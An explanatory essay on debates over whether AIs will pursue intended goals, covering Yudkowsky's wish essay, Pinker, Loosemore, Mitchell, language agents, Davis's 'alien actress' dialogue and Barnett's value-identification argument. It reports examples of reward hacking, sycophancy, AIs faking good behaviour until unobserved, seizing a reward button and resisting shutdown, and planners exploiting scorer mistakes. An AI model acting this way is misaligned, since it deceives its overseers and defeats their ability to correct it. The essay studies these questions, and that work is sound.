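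The delay also weakens Yudkowsky's testimony a little. By 2018 he had spent many years thinking about how AIs might acquire the wrong goals. Anyone in that position might remember an old example as being about the problem that now seemed most important.

### The preface to the wish essay

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface to his 2007 essay about the Outcome Pump, the device that blows up a building to get someone's mother out. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had once expected superintelligent machines to have great difficulty understanding human values. He called that claim obviously false. He said the example was "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all", and that he would have used an AI if he had been writing about what AIs can't do.

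Readers disputed the second claim more than the first. The wish essay begins by sorting genies into kinds, and Yudkowsky puts the Outcome Pump among those for which no wish is safe. He also discusses more intelligent genies. His essay *Lost Purposes*, dated 25 November 2007, describes people who go astray when they "wish to the genie of an imagined AI" and links to the wish essay. One early commenter on the wish essay assumed that its lessons about genies applied to AI.

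The preface therefore relies heavily on the word "literally". The Outcome Pump is not an AI, but Yudkowsky was using it to make a point about powerful AIs, as one of his critics argued at length. Probably the best defence of the essay came in a reply to this critic, which argued that a mindless device lets a writer discuss how complicated a task is without discussing any particular machine that might perform it. The critic accepted this but answered that the essay is also about powerful genies, including intelligent ones.

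The essay's discussion of intelligent genies also supports Yudkowsky's main point. He writes that greater intelligence makes genies more dangerous because they find methods that would never occur to us, much as a chimpanzee wouldn't think of using a nuclear weapon. He doesn't suggest that they misunderstand the wish. He also writes that a safe genie must *share* the values that led someone to make the wish, which is a stronger requirement than knowing those values.

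Still, readers could easily conclude that knowledge was the hard part. One early commenter argued that a genie would have to know all of a person's judgements before it could share them. The person would have to explain how they felt about every possible circumstance, or program the genie to work it out, and both would probably be harder than they sounded. The commenter thought this was essentially the problem Yudkowsky had already described.

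That goes beyond the essay, which makes no prediction about how easily a machine could learn what people want. But in 2007 Yudkowsky didn't distinguish a machine learning people's values from a machine adopting them as clearly as he did in the preface, and a reader thinking about how to program a genie would have had to make it do both. The preface is right about what the essay doesn't claim, but less fair in suggesting that the choice of a mindless device should have made this obvious.

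### The story without paperclips

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: The Case Against Superintelligent AI* in 2025. Harris (2025) interviewed them about the book that September in *Can We Survive AI?*, and they discussed the possibility that AIs would develop survival instincts. One of the book's chapters is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", a fair summary of the failed-training reading.

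The argument relies on the usual comparison with evolution and doesn't need a factory owner or a careless wish. Many people understand that natural selection favoured having more children, but very few organise their lives around it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence would similarly know what its makers had wanted from it, and that this knowledge would give it no reason to want the same thing.

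The comparison with natural selection shows how a mind can understand the process that shaped it and still want something else. It is a weaker guide to how often this will happen, because natural selection couldn't look ahead, examine what people wanted, or change the process before they became powerful. Engineers can try to do all three, though they might fail.

One critic questioned how strange the resulting goals would be. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed harmful behaviour by existing chatbots as evidence that AIs have alien drives. The critic replied that the behaviour looked human. A chatbot that produces antisemitic abuse, for example, is imitating real people, and most chatbots rarely behave this way.

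Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the companies weren't trying to build an antisemitic chatbot, so the example still shows that training can produce something its makers didn't choose. That supports the first half of the squiggle story, that an AI fails to acquire the intended goal. The critic is disputing the second half, that the goal it acquires instead is worthless even to a cosmopolitan, someone open to values very different from our own. An AI with recognisably human faults could be extremely dangerous without wanting to turn the universe into tiny molecular squiggles.

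## Does a language model that understands intentions refute the stories?

A *language model* is a program trained to predict text, and companies usually train it further to follow instructions. The models behind today's chatbots can generally work out what someone means by a loosely worded request. Many people conclude that the stories were wrong, by an argument like this:

1. The stories predict that a very capable machine will miss what people mean.
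2. Language models are very capable, and they usually grasp what people mean.
3. So the stories are wrong.

The argument that language models understand intentions works well against the version of the story in which a machine mistakes the words of an order for its intent, but poorly against Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who both expected a superintelligence to understand people. Critics have therefore added that language models also *do* what people mean, which is harder to answer. Schneier and Raghavan, in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), complain that no major benchmark measures how often models do this.

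### The objection before chatbots

The objection predates the language models that now seem to support it. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people and later fills the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In 2006 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied that an AI able to control a galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky answered that even a million training pictures might not exclude the molecular version if none of them showed it. And an AI that did exclude it would fill the galaxy with real smiling faces, which would not be much better.

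Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, sided with Hibbard and tried to identify the mistake. He mainly criticized the story of the dopamine drip, whose AI he called a nanny. He thought such stories assume an AI built from explicit logical statements, which has a written goal and calculates which action best achieves it. They also assume that once this AI reaches a conclusion, nothing can make it suspect that its reasoning has gone wrong. He called this second assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".

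But a superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it had to cut its calculations short. It would know it was fallible while acting as if it weren't. Loosemore thought no intelligent system could tolerate this contradiction, and that even a badly designed one would rebuild itself to remove it.

But the nanny, like the genie that knows but doesn't care, need not be wrong about anything. If it knows that it makes mistakes, it has a reason to check whether the drip raises the quantity in its goal, but no reason to pursue a different quantity. Similarly, a chess program can be very uncertain whether a sacrifice will work without any uncertainty about its goal, checkmate.

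Loosemore was more persuasive about how a mind might be built. His alternative was a system of many small parts that adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints at once. Its goals would be spread through the system and sensitive to context, so no single badly written line could ruin everything. He pointed out that nobody had built a human-level AI of the logical kind, while about seven billion human minds already worked the other way. Language models are neural networks without a written goal, so they are closer to his alternative than to the logical AI he criticised. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a related complaint in his 2015 review of Bostrom's book, which was that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had treated a danger of reward-maximising machines as a danger of AI in general.

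Loosemore and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether an AI could check its plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky thought this was a good idea but worried that an AI whose goal was to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that was supposed to consult people before acting would operate on their brains first. They seem to have had different designs in mind. An AI built to maximise approval could get much more of it by rewiring its programmers, but an AI that may do nothing without permission would need their permission to do that. Loosemore's design is clearly better, though its makers would still have to get the AI to follow the rule, and to define asking so that the AI couldn't influence the answer in some subtler way.

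A reader of Loosemore's paper replied that the drip and the smiley faces were only illustrations, and that engineers could guard against any particular disaster but couldn't expect to think of them all. The reader admitted that this didn't fully answer Loosemore, who had claimed that intelligence would in general make an AI careful.

### Is understanding people part of being intelligent?

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known version of the objection in his book *Enlightenment Now*, which Popular Science excerpted as *We're told to fear robots* (2018). He called the paperclip and genie scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary blunders about what people want. Pinker thought intelligence included interpreting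 a speaker's intentions in context and balancing conflicting goals. He wrote that only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "Grab the waiter" by lifting the man over its head.

His claim was about what any real intelligence would have to include, and he didn't base it on the programs of the time. He described those as idiot savants, and mentioned one that captioned a picture of an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac. Language models have since made his claim look quite plausible.

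However, Pinker had argued a few pages earlier that intelligence doesn't come with any particular goals. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote, so a clever machine needn't want to dominate anyone. It could be like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. But if intelligence can serve a shmoo's goals, it can serve a paperclip maximizer's too. Pinker can reasonably say that a superintelligence would understand what people want, but by his own argument he needs a separate reason to think it would have the goal of acting on that understanding.

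In another passage, which appears in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker calls a system that pursues one goal and ignores all others "artificially stupid". But a machine can be stupid in this sense and still be extremely good at getting iron. Pinker's stronger argument is about people. He says that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a system and give it power.

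He expected engineers to develop AI gradually, test it, and keep adjusting it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view of the technology in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distrust drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI, and would rather make society more resilient. If AI does spread like earlier technologies, the owners of a system that often misread commands would probably see it fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it an important one.

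This is a good reason not to expect a literal-minded machine to take over the world. It is less reassuring about a machine that understands people well, because such a machine may also understand what its testers hope to see. Bostrom worries that an AI like this might cooperate only until it no longer needs to. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, denies that people could rely on controlling advanced AI without also aligning it (giving it suitable goals).

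The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell went further than Pinker in 2022, in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*. She doubted that a machine could surpass people at every mental task and still lack common sense, or that it could get that far with no goals of its own until somebody inserted one. She had once used a computer with a command called DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), which guessed what she had intended when she typed something wrong, but she agreed that machines often misconstrue their instructions. One programmer rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for speed and punished it whenever its front bumper hit something, so it learned to drive backwards.

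Mitchell's reason was that human intelligence is closely tied to people's goals, their sense of self and the society they live in. So she and Pinker reject the same stories for nearly opposite reasons. He thinks goals are separate from intelligence, and she thinks they probably aren't.

If Mitchell is right, the orthogonality thesis has a serious problem, but the evidence for her view comes from people, the only highly intelligent creatures anyone has studied in detail. Her view also isn't very comforting. She thinks an AI's goals couldn't easily be inserted and would have to develop through something like an upbringing. Someone who holds the failed-training reading would agree that builders can't simply insert a goal, and would ask what happens if the upbringing goes wrong.

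### Goals written in English

Language models made it possible to turn Pinker's general point into an engineering proposal. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) discusses *language agents*, programs that use a language model to pursue a goal written in ordinary sentences. The program keeps a file of sentences that serve as the agent's memories, beliefs and plans. It repeatedly gives the relevant ones to the model and asks what to do next. In one experiment, set in a simulated town called Smallville, an agent named Sam Moore had the goal of running in a local election, and by the end of the day he had the whole town discussing his chances.

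Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare this with an earlier attempt to train an AI to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. The engineers rewarded it according to the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to turn the brick upside down. With a language agent, the engineers could write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model would not interpret flipping the brick over as following the instruction.

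They think a written goal would also help with failed training. Another AI learned to open chests with keys in a place where keys were scarce. When it moved to a place with plenty of keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need, as though collecting keys were the goal. A language agent can read that the goal is to open chests and work out that spare keys are useless.

To see how much difference this could make, they started from estimates by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Assuming that someone builds human-level AI, he gave a 40% chance that it would be much harder to build safe systems than equally capable ones that might seek power. Given that, he put the chance that some systems would meet a situation that set them off at 65%, the chance that they would permanently take power from humanity at 40%, and the chance that this would be a catastrophe at 95%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini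 lowered the first three numbers, once by a lot and once more cautiously:

Carlsmith: 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

Large reductions: 0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05%

Smaller reductions: 0.2 × 0.49 × 0.2 × 0.95 ≈ 1.9%

Language agents therefore make catastrophe about 200 times less likely in one calculation and about five times less likely in the other. The gap is large because small disagreements multiply. Neither set of reductions comes from a measurement, and all of them depend on the sentence in the file actually determining what the agent does.

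The language model that reads an agent's English goal was itself trained, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe how that training can go wrong. An AI that people trained by approving or rejecting its behaviour learned to hold its arm between the camera and a ball, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. Language models trained on human approval tend to tell people what they want to hear. Writing the agent's goal in English avoids one badly chosen score, but another may already have shaped the model during training.

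They illustrate this worry with a future model, GPT-10, that plans a Valentine's Day party in a way that secretly serves its own ends. They doubt that it could do this, because nobody would have told the model that its answers were steering an agent, and it would have to keep any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it. A less capable model could also check each plan. These are sensible precautions, but the first depends on the model not knowing its own situation. A model trained specifically to act as an agent could presumably guess that someone would carry out its plans.

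AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) gives a different reason to doubt that language models' goals will stay humanlike. It argues that the models have vaguely human goals because they learned by imitating human text, so it is hard to picture one endlessly re-counting a user's paperclips. But newer *reasoning models* go through a second stage of training, which rewards whatever chains of reasoning lead to correct answers in subjects such as mathematics. Chess programs learned strategies no person would have chosen in a similar way, and this training could make language models less humanlike again.

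### Understanding was never in doubt

Yudkowsky answered the numbered argument in a 2024 comment on his wish essay. He wrote that if anyone had asked him in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict how people would want their grandmother rescued (in the essay it was a mother), he would have said "OBVIOUSLY yes". He had always expected superintelligent machines to know everything relevant about human preferences, but he doubted that it would be easy to make them care.

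He explained this by distinguishing an agent's beliefs from its preferences. When the paperclip maximizer averages the possible outcomes of an action, its beliefs supply the probabilities, P, and its preferences supply the values, U.

Everything the maximizer learns about people, including what would horrify them, improves P. The wish essay is about how much information has to go into U. Yudkowsky guessed a few tens of thousands of bits and used 13,333 as an example. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. He thought any figure between a hundred bits and a billion would pose much the same problem. He also allowed that getting the information in might be as easy as having people type 13,333 yes-or-no answers, since the essay didn't address how hard that step would be.

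A language model that correctly answers questions about the grandmother shows that the information can get into P, but not that anyone can get it into U, or that the model has anything like a U.

So the numbered argument starts from a false claim about Yudkowsky, and Bostrom explicitly rules it out in his 2014 book. But Muehlhauser and Helm did imagine a Golem Genie without common sense, and Loosemore cited them as proof that people took the idea seriously. Many popular versions also have a machine that doesn't understand what was intended.

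### Models that do what people mean

Several readers told Yudkowsky that he had answered the wrong objection. They accepted that knowing what people want differs from being motivated by it, but argued that a language model trained to follow instructions both knows what someone wants and mostly does it. One reader admitted there were exceptions, such as a model that keeps rhyming when asked for a poem without rhymes, even though it may well know the difference.

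A much better argument is that the machines people have actually built act on what they understand, at least as far as their behavior shows. Yudkowsky had already conceded that training could get models to use their knowledge of people "willingly" when they predict text. He thought it was a mistake to conclude that alignment is easy, but wrote that explaining why would take a separate post. His comment therefore refutes the argument about understanding but not this one.

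Another reader pointed out that the order of events has changed. Models came to understand intentions while they were still fairly weak, so people can now train a model towards a goal it already understands. The reader didn't think this solved the problem, since a model could meet the training target whether it cares about the goal, is deceiving its trainers, or relates to the goal in some more detached way. But this early understanding removes the strongest reason to think programmers must write down their values in advance, and people who tell the older stories should say so.

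The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why helpful chatbots shouldn't give people hope. Soares gave the usual answer, that an AI that mostly does what people want during training might stop doing so once it became more capable.

### The alien actress

Zack Davis's 2023 dialogue *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* presents both sides of this disagreement unusually fairly. Simplicia, the optimist, shows Doomimir, the pessimist, that the language model GPT-4 will agree to let her shut it down and change its goals. She takes this as an example of *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction. Doomimir says the model is only playing a part, and would play a cat or a rock just as readily.

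Simplicia accepts that the language model may be only one part of a system, as long as that part works out what to do. If someone says "I spilled something", a robot with a language model can turn this into the steps of finding a sponge, picking it up and bringing it over. It chooses these steps by drawing on patterns in how people behave, rather than by searching every possible action for the one that scores highest.

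Doomimir then asks her to imagine that someone has captured an alien and forced it to act in a play. A clever alien could learn all its lines, but the director couldn't tell from its character's obedience whether the alien was planning to rebel after the show.

Simplicia replies that the alien had goals before anyone taught it to act, and it learned its lines to avoid punishment. Nobody has found a creature like that inside a language model, which begins as a network with random settings and gets whatever goals and abilities it has from training. She also gives an example of training that worked better than a pessimist might have expected. Researchers trained a small network on 80% of the possible sums in arithmetic modulo 59, where numbers wrap round to zero after 58. The network learned a method that gave the right answers to the other 20%.

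There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 such sums, so about 696 were missing from the training set. Each missing sum could have any of 59 answers, which makes 59⁶⁹⁶ ways to complete the table, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The network learned the only correct one. If training picked at random among all the possibilities that fit the examples, there would have been almost no chance of this happening.

The example is a good reply to anyone who treats an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, but it doesn't show that training will find the *intended* goal. The missing sums were of the same kind as the ones in training, and the researchers had the answers. Nobody has the answers for what an AI should do when it is more powerful than its makers, and the AI won't have been in that situation before. Doomimir falls back on the comparison with evolution. Simplicia points out that people in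 modern cities still eat, tell stories and make friends as their ancestors did. Doomimir replies that this looks like success to her only because she is human and happens to like those things.

Simplicia and Doomimir disagree less than they seem to. Simplicia agrees that obedience would probably break down in a sufficiently powerful agent, since a servant with magical powers who enjoyed taking orders might use those powers to make her bossier. She wants to know when this would happen and in what kinds of systems. Doomimir thinks that anyone running a machine that would kill them if it had enough computing power should not rely on it having too little. In a sequel, *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia complains that he has ruled out on principle that training for something could ever produce it, although engineers get what they train for all the time.

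Readers of Davis's *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* found weaknesses on both sides. One thought Simplicia had conceded too much. This reader argued that from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the models had become far better at predicting text without any sign of a hidden agent growing along with that ability, and saw no reason why one should appear later. If that is right, the models are neither hiding goals of their own nor loyally serving anyone, and the good behaviour of a system without goals is weak evidence about how a system with goals would behave. Other readers expected companies to build goal-directed systems anyway, because they would be profitable.

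Another reader objected that Simplicia had only asked the model a question about being shut down, and nobody had tried to shut it down. He thought a better test would let a language agent work on a task, insert a note in its observations that the user was about to switch it off, and see what it planned to do. Someone else suggested giving a model a command that supposedly deleted it permanently, then telling it to shut itself down and seeing whether it used the command. The reader who made the objection expected language agents to pass this sort of test, but he doubted that it would matter much because he didn't expect agents of that design to become very powerful.

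### How much does good behaviour prove?

The actress can make it seem as though good behaviour is no evidence at all. That depends on how likely a badly motivated AI would be to behave well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks it equally likely that training has produced an AI with suitable goals and one with alien goals. An AI with suitable goals has a 90% chance of a good record in testing. If an alien one has only a 30% chance, because it would often give itself away, then after a good record the odds in favour of suitable goals are

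0.9 to 0.3, or 3 to 1

If the alien AI is a superb actress, it also has a 90% chance of a good record, and the odds stay at

0.9 to 0.9, or 1 to 1

A weak model would probably be bad at faking helpfulness, so its helpfulness is decent evidence about its goals. That evidence weakens as models get better at planning and at recognising tests. Pessimists are right that a superintelligence's good behaviour would prove little, but that isn't true of every chatbot so far. How much we can infer from those chatbots about later systems depends on whether companies keep training them in similar ways.

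One of Yudkowsky's critics asked him to name an observation that would count against his view. One such observation might be a model that was as good as the top 1% of people at long computer tasks, carried out instructions as intended, and let people switch it off or alter it. Another might be that AI had automated most work, including research, to the point where shops sold manufactured strawberries identical cell for cell, and everyone was still alive. The request was reasonable, because someone who dismisses present good behaviour on the grounds that the machines are too weak should be able to say roughly how strong they would have to be. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which they think offers little evidence for the claim in its title.

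An AI with somewhat alien motives also wouldn't necessarily destroy the world. Carlsmith, whose estimates Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini borrowed, argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI only has to follow instructions safely. Alien motives would be disastrous in an AI that did all it could to shape the long-term future, but he doesn't think anyone should be trying to build one. An assistant with a few odd preferences leaves more room for error, as long as they don't include goals for the long-term future.

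### What the objection does to each reading

Language models that understand intentions count most against the literal-instruction reading. In its usual version, a machine that could defeat all of humanity fails to understand that a request for paperclips has limits. Much weaker machines already understand this, and it is hard to see why they would lose the ability as they improved. Language models also count somewhat against the variant in which the machine understands the order but follows its wording anyway, because they usually follow the intent. But this results from how people have trained them so far, and different training could produce different behaviour.

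The most familiar examples of the design-error reading no longer apply to a machine that understands language. Its designers can describe happiness in a paragraph instead of defining it as a count of smiles. But they still have to train the machine to act on that description, and they may reward the wrong thing during training.

A language model's ability to understand intentions is almost no evidence for or against the failed-training reading. Its obedience is evidence against that reading, but how strong that evidence is depends on how well the AI could fake obedience.

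A language model that understands intentions doesn't refute the arbitrary-goal reading. Mitchell's argument would threaten that reading if intelligence and goals turned out to be inseparable in machines as well as in people, but language models don't obviously support her. When Simplicia tells GPT-4 to be an obsessive pizza chef and asks whether it would mind if she turned off the oven for a week, it says it would, and when she tells it to obey, it does. The same model, with the same abilities, can apparently take on either goal, although Doomimir would say that she has only changed the script.

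## Did language models solve the problem of stating what people value?

In the design-error reading, builders need a rule that separates good outcomes from bad ones, and every rule they write leaves something out. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models had come close to supplying such a rule. He thought Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had expected this to be hard and should now be somewhat more hopeful.

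### A judge who answers questions

Barnett's claim is about *value identification*, the problem of producing a usable function that distinguishes outcomes people value from outcomes they do not. A function here is anything that takes a description of an outcome and returns an evaluation, such as a score from 0 to 100. Many readers thought he was claiming that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand human values, so he put a notice at the top of his post saying that he was not.

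An AI could understand people perfectly without giving anyone such a function, because it might lie about what they would like or say nothing. A restaurant can't use a wine expert's excellent judgement to choose its wines if she keeps her opinions to herself. GPT-4, by contrast, usually gives a sensible answer when people describe an outcome and ask whether it is good. In principle, they could then use those answers in a program that searches for outcomes GPT-4 rates highly.

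Barnett counted a solution as adequate if it judged outcomes about as well as people do. He thought GPT-4 was approaching that standard, and was willing to consider bets with anyone who doubted that near-future systems would meet it. He did not claim that GPT-4 wants good outcomes. An assistant can fail because its instructions don't capture what someone wants, or because it doesn't want to follow them. Value identification concerns only the first problem, and Barnett claimed that MIRI had expected both to be hard.

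His distinction between understanding and a usable function is weaker than it looks, because the model that people query is itself a trained AI. Its scores are useful only if it gives them honestly, and anyone who worries that training could produce a deceptive model has the same reason to worry about its scores. The worry is small with a model as weak as GPT-4 but grows as models become more capable.

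### What MIRI's researchers had written

Barnett's best evidence comes from Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky wrote for. One page defines value identification as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent" and distinguishing them from other outcomes, and lists the complexity of value as a central difficulty. According to another page, a nice AI might not be especially hard to build if the right thing were simple to encode, but "niceness requires a lot of work to specify".

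A third Arbital page describes the ideal function, which would take a complete physical description of the universe and return its true value. Nobody would have to write this function by hand, because a much shorter program might work it out from evidence. But according to the page, as of 2017 critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for such a program. GPT-4 is a more modest function, since it scores a description that somebody has put into words.

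Barnett also quotes Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Soares was assuming that the machine already had such a model. Getting the preferences out in usable form was a further step, which Barnett thinks GPT-4 performs.

In the 2017 talk that used the example of Mickey Mouse's broom flooding the workshop, Soares divided the critical work into two parts. The first was to design a process that learns what people value and produces an objective, U. The second was to make sure that the part of the AI that searches for high-scoring actions is correctly connected to U. He would have had little reason to mention the first part if only the second had seemed hard. Bensinger replied that the broom's problem was never a misunderstanding of the words. The example shows that even a small task is hard to express as a ranking of outcomes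 that a machine can safely maximise. This is true, but it also supports Barnett, because he is talking about the problem of expressing that ranking.

The texts are less clear on whether MIRI treated stating values as separate from getting a machine to adopt them. In its 2017 research agenda, MIRI describes a superintelligence that is meant to cure cancer and steals resources and kidnaps test subjects to do so. It warns that a machine clever enough to work out the intended goal must also be built to pursue it. MIRI uses "value learning" to mean the problem of designing an agent that learns its operators' preferences and acts on them, so when its researchers called value learning hard, they may have had both parts in mind. Barnett finds it implausible that the related term "value specification" covered both, and thinks even a very charitable reading leaves the matter ambiguous.

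In 2010 someone wrote that controlling the earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Bensinger has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected AI to become so good with language before it could match people at science in general. Barnett suspects that specifying objectives looked harder than it was because they expected AI to understand language too late for that to help anyone set its goals.

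Bensinger objected that a wrong forecast about language doesn't show that MIRI considered language a major part of the alignment problem. He is right, but the forecast would explain why researchers who expected no help from language models worked so hard to find other ways to write values down.

### Scoring plans for the burning building

Suppose the owner of the Outcome Pump, Yudkowsky's wish-granting device, stops measuring distance and instead has a language model score each rescue plan from a description of the plan and its expected result. The scores here are invented, but a current model would probably rank the plans roughly this way.

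| Plan | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A firefighter carries the mother down a ladder, and she coughs for a day | 95 |
| A firefighter rescues her but has to leave the family dog behind | 80 |
| Someone pushes a stranger back into the fire to clear the stairs for her | 3 |
| She falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck | 1 |
| The gas main explodes and throws her body clear | 0 |
| Rescue workers bring out her body after the fire | 0 |

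All six plans get her away from the centre of the building, so the old setting would reward them all. The language model rejects four, without anyone having to forbid explosions or define the outside of a building. It also handles some of the trade-offs in the wish essay, such as the dog and the stranger. This is real progress on the problem Yudkowsky illustrated in 2007.

Now suppose a planner generates many plans and carries out the one with the highest score. One plan in a million is a disaster that the model rates at 99. In this plan, someone gives the mother an injection to calm her before moving her. The description includes the drug and the dose, but not the fact that this dose will stop a frail woman's heart the next morning. The model reads about a calm, unhurt woman on the pavement and approves. If the planner considers *n* plans, the chance that it finds at least one disaster of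 this kind is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

| Plans considered | Chance of finding a disaster rated 99 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

No good plan scores above 95, so the planner chooses the injection whenever it finds it. The model is wrong about one plan in a million, but a planner that considers ten million plans almost always kills her. Considering more plans makes this more likely, because the planner picks the plan with the highest score and some of the highest scores are mistakes.

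Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about human ratings, which *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes and then questions. People who rate an AI's behaviour make systematic errors, so a machine that learned their ratings perfectly would learn the errors too. A machine that also maximised those ratings would seek out the cases that people get wrong, and Yudkowsky thinks this would kill them.

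It matters that the mistakes are systematic. Suppose the owner adds a second scoring model whose mistakes are just as rare but independent of the first model's. The chance that both models misjudge the same plan, even once in ten million plans, is only about one in 100,000. But if both models learned from similar ratings, a dose that one misses will probably be missed by the other too.

The owner could instead limit the search by having the planner carry out the first plan it finds that scores at least 90. If one plan in a hundred is a good rescue scoring 95, the planner is 10,000 times as likely to choose a good rescue as the injection. Barnett's function looks fairly safe with a planner like this. It is much less safe with a planner trained to get high scores, which might learn to leave the dangerous facts out of its descriptions. Far more than one plan in a million would then be deceptive.

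Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand judgement much better than a human's, and that doing so is inconsistent with the wish essay. In that essay, Yudkowsky wrote about the judgements "you would make", all of which fit inside one human brain. He has also written that he isn't asking for an AI with exactly human values, only for one that doesn't kill everyone. These passages support Barnett on how good the judgements need to be, but they don't settle how well a copy of those judgements has to withstand a search for its mistakes. The safe genie in the wish essay shares the wisher's values, so it has no reason to look for cases where a scorer misapplies them.

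### Pointing an AI at anything

In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky denied that he had ever expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people want, and he later replied in much the same way under the wish essay. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings, but better ones are no reason to expect anyone to build it.

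Barnett replied that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky refuted. The comparison to perpetual motion also assumes much of what is in dispute. Physics rules out perpetual motion, but nobody has shown that people can't give an AI a goal they have chosen.

Soares said, as he had in his 2018 interview, that "the lion's share" of the problem was getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at all. Bensinger agreed and called choosing the right goal a smaller but not trivial step.

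Bensinger also explained why he thinks it is harder to instil a goal than to teach a fact. He argued that reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs, because a machine that reasons badly about chemistry will probably reason badly about economics too, and its failures will show. But a machine can have the wrong goal without being worse at anything.

Suppose engineers want an AI to fill the universe with diamond. An AI that instead wants to calculate digits of pi will perform just as well in training as one with the right goal if it believes that making diamonds serves its purpose, perhaps because its programmers want diamonds. Or suppose the AI comes to like carbon atoms. Nothing in the world will correct that goal to diamonds. Once a machine reasons well, it can work out complicated facts by itself, but its builders have to put a complicated goal in deliberately. Bensinger therefore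 thinks that the complexity of a goal multiplies the difficulty of giving it to an AI.

One critic replied that engineers decide what training penalizes, so they can penalize bad conduct as well as false beliefs. For example, a model that learns never to lie will lose points for refusing to lie to Nazis, and will learn the exception. This is a good answer for conduct that the trainers can see. It doesn't help with the AI whose goal is to produce digits of pi, because that AI behaves as the trainers hope while they are watching.

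Another participant in that discussion pointed out that a very short program could phone a random stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this would solve the alignment problem. Someone replied that a stranger would be slow and wouldn't know the context, whereas a language model could be part of the same system and follow every step of its reasoning. That reply addresses the practical problems with phoning a stranger, but it doesn't explain why the AI would act on the answer.

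Barnett and Yudkowsky returned to the question in October 2024, in the comments on the wish essay. Barnett argued that with a reliable scoring function, the problem would become getting an AI to care about that function, which is easier than getting it to care about something as complicated as human values. Yudkowsky replied that even a perfect function would at most simplify some approaches that are still too hard, because nobody knows how to make an AI care about any chosen thing. The function also has to exist physically. If a person presses a button to give the score, the AI may be able to score just as well by drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button.

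Barnett answered that his point was narrowly about outer alignment, or whether people can set a good goal. The difficulty of inner alignment, getting an AI to acquire that goal, does not rebut it. He was also more optimistic about supervision, because evaluating a plan tends to be easier than coming up with one, and people can get help from tools that have no goals of their own. The injection shows that evaluation stops being easy when the fact that matters is missing from what the evaluator sees.

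Barnett is right about the logic, but how much hope his point offers depends on how likely an AI is to adopt the goal we state, which he leaves aside. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success requires both a good goal and an AI that adopts it, and that language models have raised the chance of stating a good goal from 10% to 90%.

If the AI has a 50% chance of adopting it: 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% before, 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% after

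If the AI has a 1% chance of adopting it: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1% before, 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% after

Success becomes nine times as likely in both cases. Someone who starts with the first estimate should be very relieved, while someone who starts with the second still expects to fail more than 99% of the time. Much of the disagreement between Barnett and MIRI seems to be about which estimate is closer to the truth.

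### How much does a short description help?

One reader summarized the disagreement in terms of amounts of information, and Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate. In it, MIRI holds that human values are a small target that an AI is unlikely to hit by chance, while Barnett holds that a very short message can now point to them: ask GPT what is good.

Another commenter thought the length of the message was the wrong thing to measure. What counts is how simple the desired goal is compared with other goals that would do equally well in training. Suppose that, for a model with a certain amount of knowledge, it takes 40 bits to pick out "what people value" and 30 to pick out "whatever gets a high rating". Suppose too that each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a goal. The odds in favour of the goal of high ratings are then

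2⁴⁰⁻³⁰ = 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1

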